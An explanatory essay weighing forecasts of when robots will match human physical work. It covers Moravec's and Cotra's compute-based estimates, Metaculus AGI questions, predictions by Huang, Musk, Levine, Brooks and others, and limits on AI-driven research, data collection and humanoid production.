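Predicted dates for robots that can do a person's work range from 2026 to the late 2030s and beyond. Forecasters disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what they expect more computing power to do. Those who think faster processors and larger networks will be enough with today's data can predict an early date, while those who think companies must first pay for more data have to add the years it takes to collect. A third group expects AI systems to do the research, so their date depends on when those systems arrive.

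### Moravec's hardware dates

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s. NVIDIA's Thor, which fits inside a robot, exceeds his estimate of the brain's speed, so by that estimate he was right. He did not expect machines of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence until 2050, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

Moravec's record suggests that hardware progress is much easier to predict than when robots will become skilled. He expected factory computers to train robots on large sets of examples, which puts him closest to the cautious reading of the claim. But the time needed to collect those examples can't be predicted from the speed of chips.

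### Cotra's forecast from training compute

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used computing power to date "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, her method treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress. It works roughly as follows:

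1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such an AI, using several comparisons with biology. One starts from the computing power of a human brain, and another from all the calculation that animal brains did during evolution.
2. Estimate how fast the largest training runs will grow as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP.
3. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the amount needed.

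If growth is steady, the last step is

years = log(FLOP needed ÷ FLOP available) ÷ log(growth per year)

GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times as much. The available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would reach that level in about 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

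Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The 2052 date now looks late. She expected computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of by 30 per cent. Tom Davidson's later model of the same type gives a date of 2030 when updated with Epoch AI's figures.

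That correction concerns the computation behind leading AI models in general. It doesn't apply to robots, because robot makers use only a small fraction of the computation they could get. Nobody has shown that the number of demonstrations a robot needs falls by a factor of three every year.

The forecast also left the role of the body unclear. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work for general readers, focuses on AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Some of those activities are physical, such as preparing laboratory samples, but an AI might direct people to do them. Cotra mentioned motor control, alongside vision and language, as a partly separate problem on which researchers might also have to make progress. This was one of her reasons for assuming algorithms would improve slowly. That assumption made her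 forecast too late for software, but it may turn out to be justified for robots.

### Forecasts that leave out the body

Many current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do not cover physical work. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, used a definition that covers mainly non-physical occupations. An AI system could meet this definition without being able to do a plumber's or a cleaner's job.

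The forecasting website Metaculus has two relevant questions, only one of which includes a physical test. The other asks when a "weakly general" AI system will appear. An early version of that question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests: a conversation test, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of them requires a robot, though the game requires controlling a character on a screen.

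The second question, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has harder conditions. A copy on the prediction market Manifold gives an older wording of them in full. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also answer questions from many fields of expertise and solve programming problems at the level of a job interview. When connected to suitable robotic hardware, it must follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or do something equivalent.

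In October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. The physical part of the second question may not explain all of the three years and two months between them. That question also has a harder conversation test and different tests of knowledge and programming, and any of these could account for part of the difference. The two questions don't have exactly the same forecasters either.

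The assembly test is also much easier than general physical intelligence in one respect, because a single success is enough. A robot that completes the model in 2 per cent of attempts has an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. The question can also resolve without a public demonstration, if the developers credibly state that their system meets the conditions. The three-year estimate could therefore be far too short for a robot that assembles things reliably in a stranger's home.

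Both medians also move a lot. In October 2025 the median for the general system was June 2033, and over the next twelve months it moved more than two and a half years earlier. As recently as June 2026, Metaculus listed the median for the weakly general system as 23 June 2028. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, about conversation and programming, or about all of them, but it's impossible to tell which from the medians.

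### Dates from people who build robots

Roboticists and company leaders make more direct predictions about physical work, but most of them have money at stake. Several of the statements below come from *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon*, an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review that Newsroom America summarises in *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026). Brooks's statement comes from Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, and Sergey Levine's comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

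| Speaker | Date of statement | Prediction | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | January 2026 | Humanoids match human ability in 2026 | Runs NVIDIA, which sells chips for robots and for training them |
| Elon Musk | 2026 | Public sales of the Optimus humanoid possible by the end of 2027 | Runs Tesla, which makes Optimus |
| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Robots can run a household on their own by 2030 (his median estimate) | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |
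| Jonathan Hurst | 2026 | Ten years until robots do useful work in homes | Works for Agility Robotics, which supplies warehouses and factories |
| Rodney Brooks | September 2025 | More than ten years until humanoids with even minimal dexterity are profitable | Co-founded a maker of wheeled warehouse robots |
| Yann LeCun | January 2026 | No date, but no humanoid maker knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful | Founded a company that develops world models |

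Huang and Musk expect the advances behind chatbots to give robots humanlike movement too, according to MIT Technology Review. This is close to the most ambitious reading of the claim, and their predictions have a poor record so far. In March 2025 Huang called general-purpose humanoids "a few-years-away problem", and ten months later he said they would match people within the year. By December 2026 none had. Musk had earlier said that Tesla would start selling Optimus in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot*). That date has since slipped by up to a year, and even then the robot could go on sale long before it is very capable.

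Levine's reason is different. He expects robots to improve quickly once they are useful enough to sell, because the data they collect at work will make the next version better. He therefore agrees with the cautious reading that today's data is insufficient, and his predicted date depends on how soon the first useful robots reach customers.

Hurst and LeCun doubt that more data will be enough. Hurst calls that premise fundamentally flawed, and LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robotics. LeCun proposes predicting abstract features of a scene, as RoboJEPA does. Neither view implies a particular date, since a better method could appear next year or in 2045. Hurst's figure of ten years is presumably a judgement about how long such research usually takes.

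Brooks's main objection is that humanoid makers have no good way to record touch. His prediction is hard to test. The humanoid Digit already carries containers for a paying customer, but someone would have to decide whether that work takes minimal dexterity and makes a profit. Brooks does expect some robots to succeed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he thinks that in 15 years the successful ones will have wheels and several arms, and that people will still call them humanoids.

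Unlike most forecasters, Brooks has kept a public record of his predictions. In 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has reviewed them every year since. The Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026) reports his latest verdict that they held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028, and in January 2026 he saw no general-purpose solution in sight.

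That is a better record than Huang's or Musk's, but Brooks scores his own predictions, and many of them are "no earlier than" dates. These favour a pessimist because they are wrong only if the technology arrives early, whereas a promise to deliver by a certain year is wrong if it arrives late. His more specific doubts about dexterity have been less accurate. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key within months after he endorsed an estimate that would have ruled it out.

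Observers who don't sell robots are also cautious. After speaking to many people in the industry, Understanding AI concluded in September 2026 that humanoids would need many years, and maybe decades, to catch up with human workers. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin says humanoids have improved sharply at RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, where they now fall less often and no longer need people following them around. He credits a combination of better hardware, algorithms and training, but says the field still doesn't have functioning general-purpose humanoids. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests that several specialised robots working together might be able to do what one humanoid could. If she is right, robots could take over much physical work before any single machine has general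 physical intelligence.

### Letting AI do the research

Some people expect general physical intelligence to come indirectly, from AI that does the research. According to Newman, many people in San Francisco's AI community believe that AI in data centres will soon take over intellectual work and that humanoids will then take over physical work, including building more humanoids. Set out as an argument, this route has five premises:

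1. More computing power will produce AI systems that do research at least as well as people.
2. These systems will improve the software that controls robots.
3. They will design better hands and bodies.
4. They will find ways to get the missing data.
5. Building and testing the results won't take so long that it cancels the advantage.

The first premise has considerable support among forecasters. In 2023, Davidson changed a version of Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding those months to the median date for the weakly general system gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can assemble the model Ferrari. Adding medians is crude, and only 357 people had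 answered the question about superintelligence. But the result suggests that many forecasters expect AI to far surpass humans at research before, or at about the same time as, it learns a fairly modest robotic skill.

AI systems that do research would probably help robots soonest by improving their software. They could write new training methods and test them in simulation day and night. They would still need real trials, because simulators model contact badly, but a large laboratory can run those in parallel. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a policy that succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts and one that succeeds in 90 per cent, a laboratory would need about 430 attempts with each. At two minutes an attempt, one robot would need 29 hours to compare the two policies, and 20 robots would need an hour and a half.

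Hardware takes longer, because someone has to build a new hand and find out how it fails. Suppose each new version takes six months, half for design and half for building and testing. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the whole cycle still takes 3.3 months. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

where *s* is the share of the time that physical steps take and *k* is how much faster everything else becomes. With *s* at one half, no amount of intelligence in the design work can more than double the speed.

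AI could also shorten the physical steps. A test machine making ten bends a second would reach Reflex's target of 20 million bends in 23 days, while a robot's wires would take nearly four years of ordinary use. The test is useful only if fast bending wears out the wires in the same way as years in a greasy kitchen, which engineers would have to check against robots that have worked in one. Better simulation could reduce the number of prototypes, but it would first need measurements of how real materials behave.

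Data collection has a similar limit. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times points out that world models struggle with situations outside their training data, so someone eventually has to gather real-world data. The start-up Asimov runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear sensors. The first three-hour clean is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because Asimov's models learn less from a home it has already recorded. An AI could choose which homes to record next, but it couldn't speed up the cleaning.

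The number of robots matters more than how well anyone manages them. A fleet of 10,000, each working eight hours a day, would need 30 years to accumulate the 100,000 years of experience in Goldberg's comparison, while 1.5 million would need 73 days. Robots may need far less experience, especially if AI researchers find methods that learn from fewer examples. Otherwise, the indirect route depends on how fast factories can produce robots.

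### Robots that assemble their siblings

Alex Gajewski of Pantograph told The Economist that a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years, in effect by the end of 2028. He runs a robotics laboratory, so he has a stake in short timelines, and he assumes that robots will have reliable dexterity.

Even if he is right, assembling a robot would show that robots can do difficult assembly work, but not that they can clean a stranger's kitchen. The robot would do the same job repeatedly, in a place that people had arranged for it, with parts made in other factories.

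Parts would also limit how fast the robots could multiply. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined the supply of reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, or 9,600 a week. If 1,000 robots could each assemble another robot every week, and the new robots did the same, they would need parts for 16,000 robots in the fifth week, well above the 9,600 that current reducer production could supply.

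Suppliers also need time to expand. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. If humanoids became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, they think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible, compared with about 16,000 in 2025. These estimates assume that people run the factories. They exclude superintelligent managers and robots that help build robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to matter only after the first few waves of production.

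A fleet of that size could collect enormous amounts of experience, but the scenario starts with robots that can already do most manual work. If robots need that experience to become so capable, companies will first have to sell many less capable robots. Demand for these robots is still small. The research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Hindustan Times, found that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for over 60 per cent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026.
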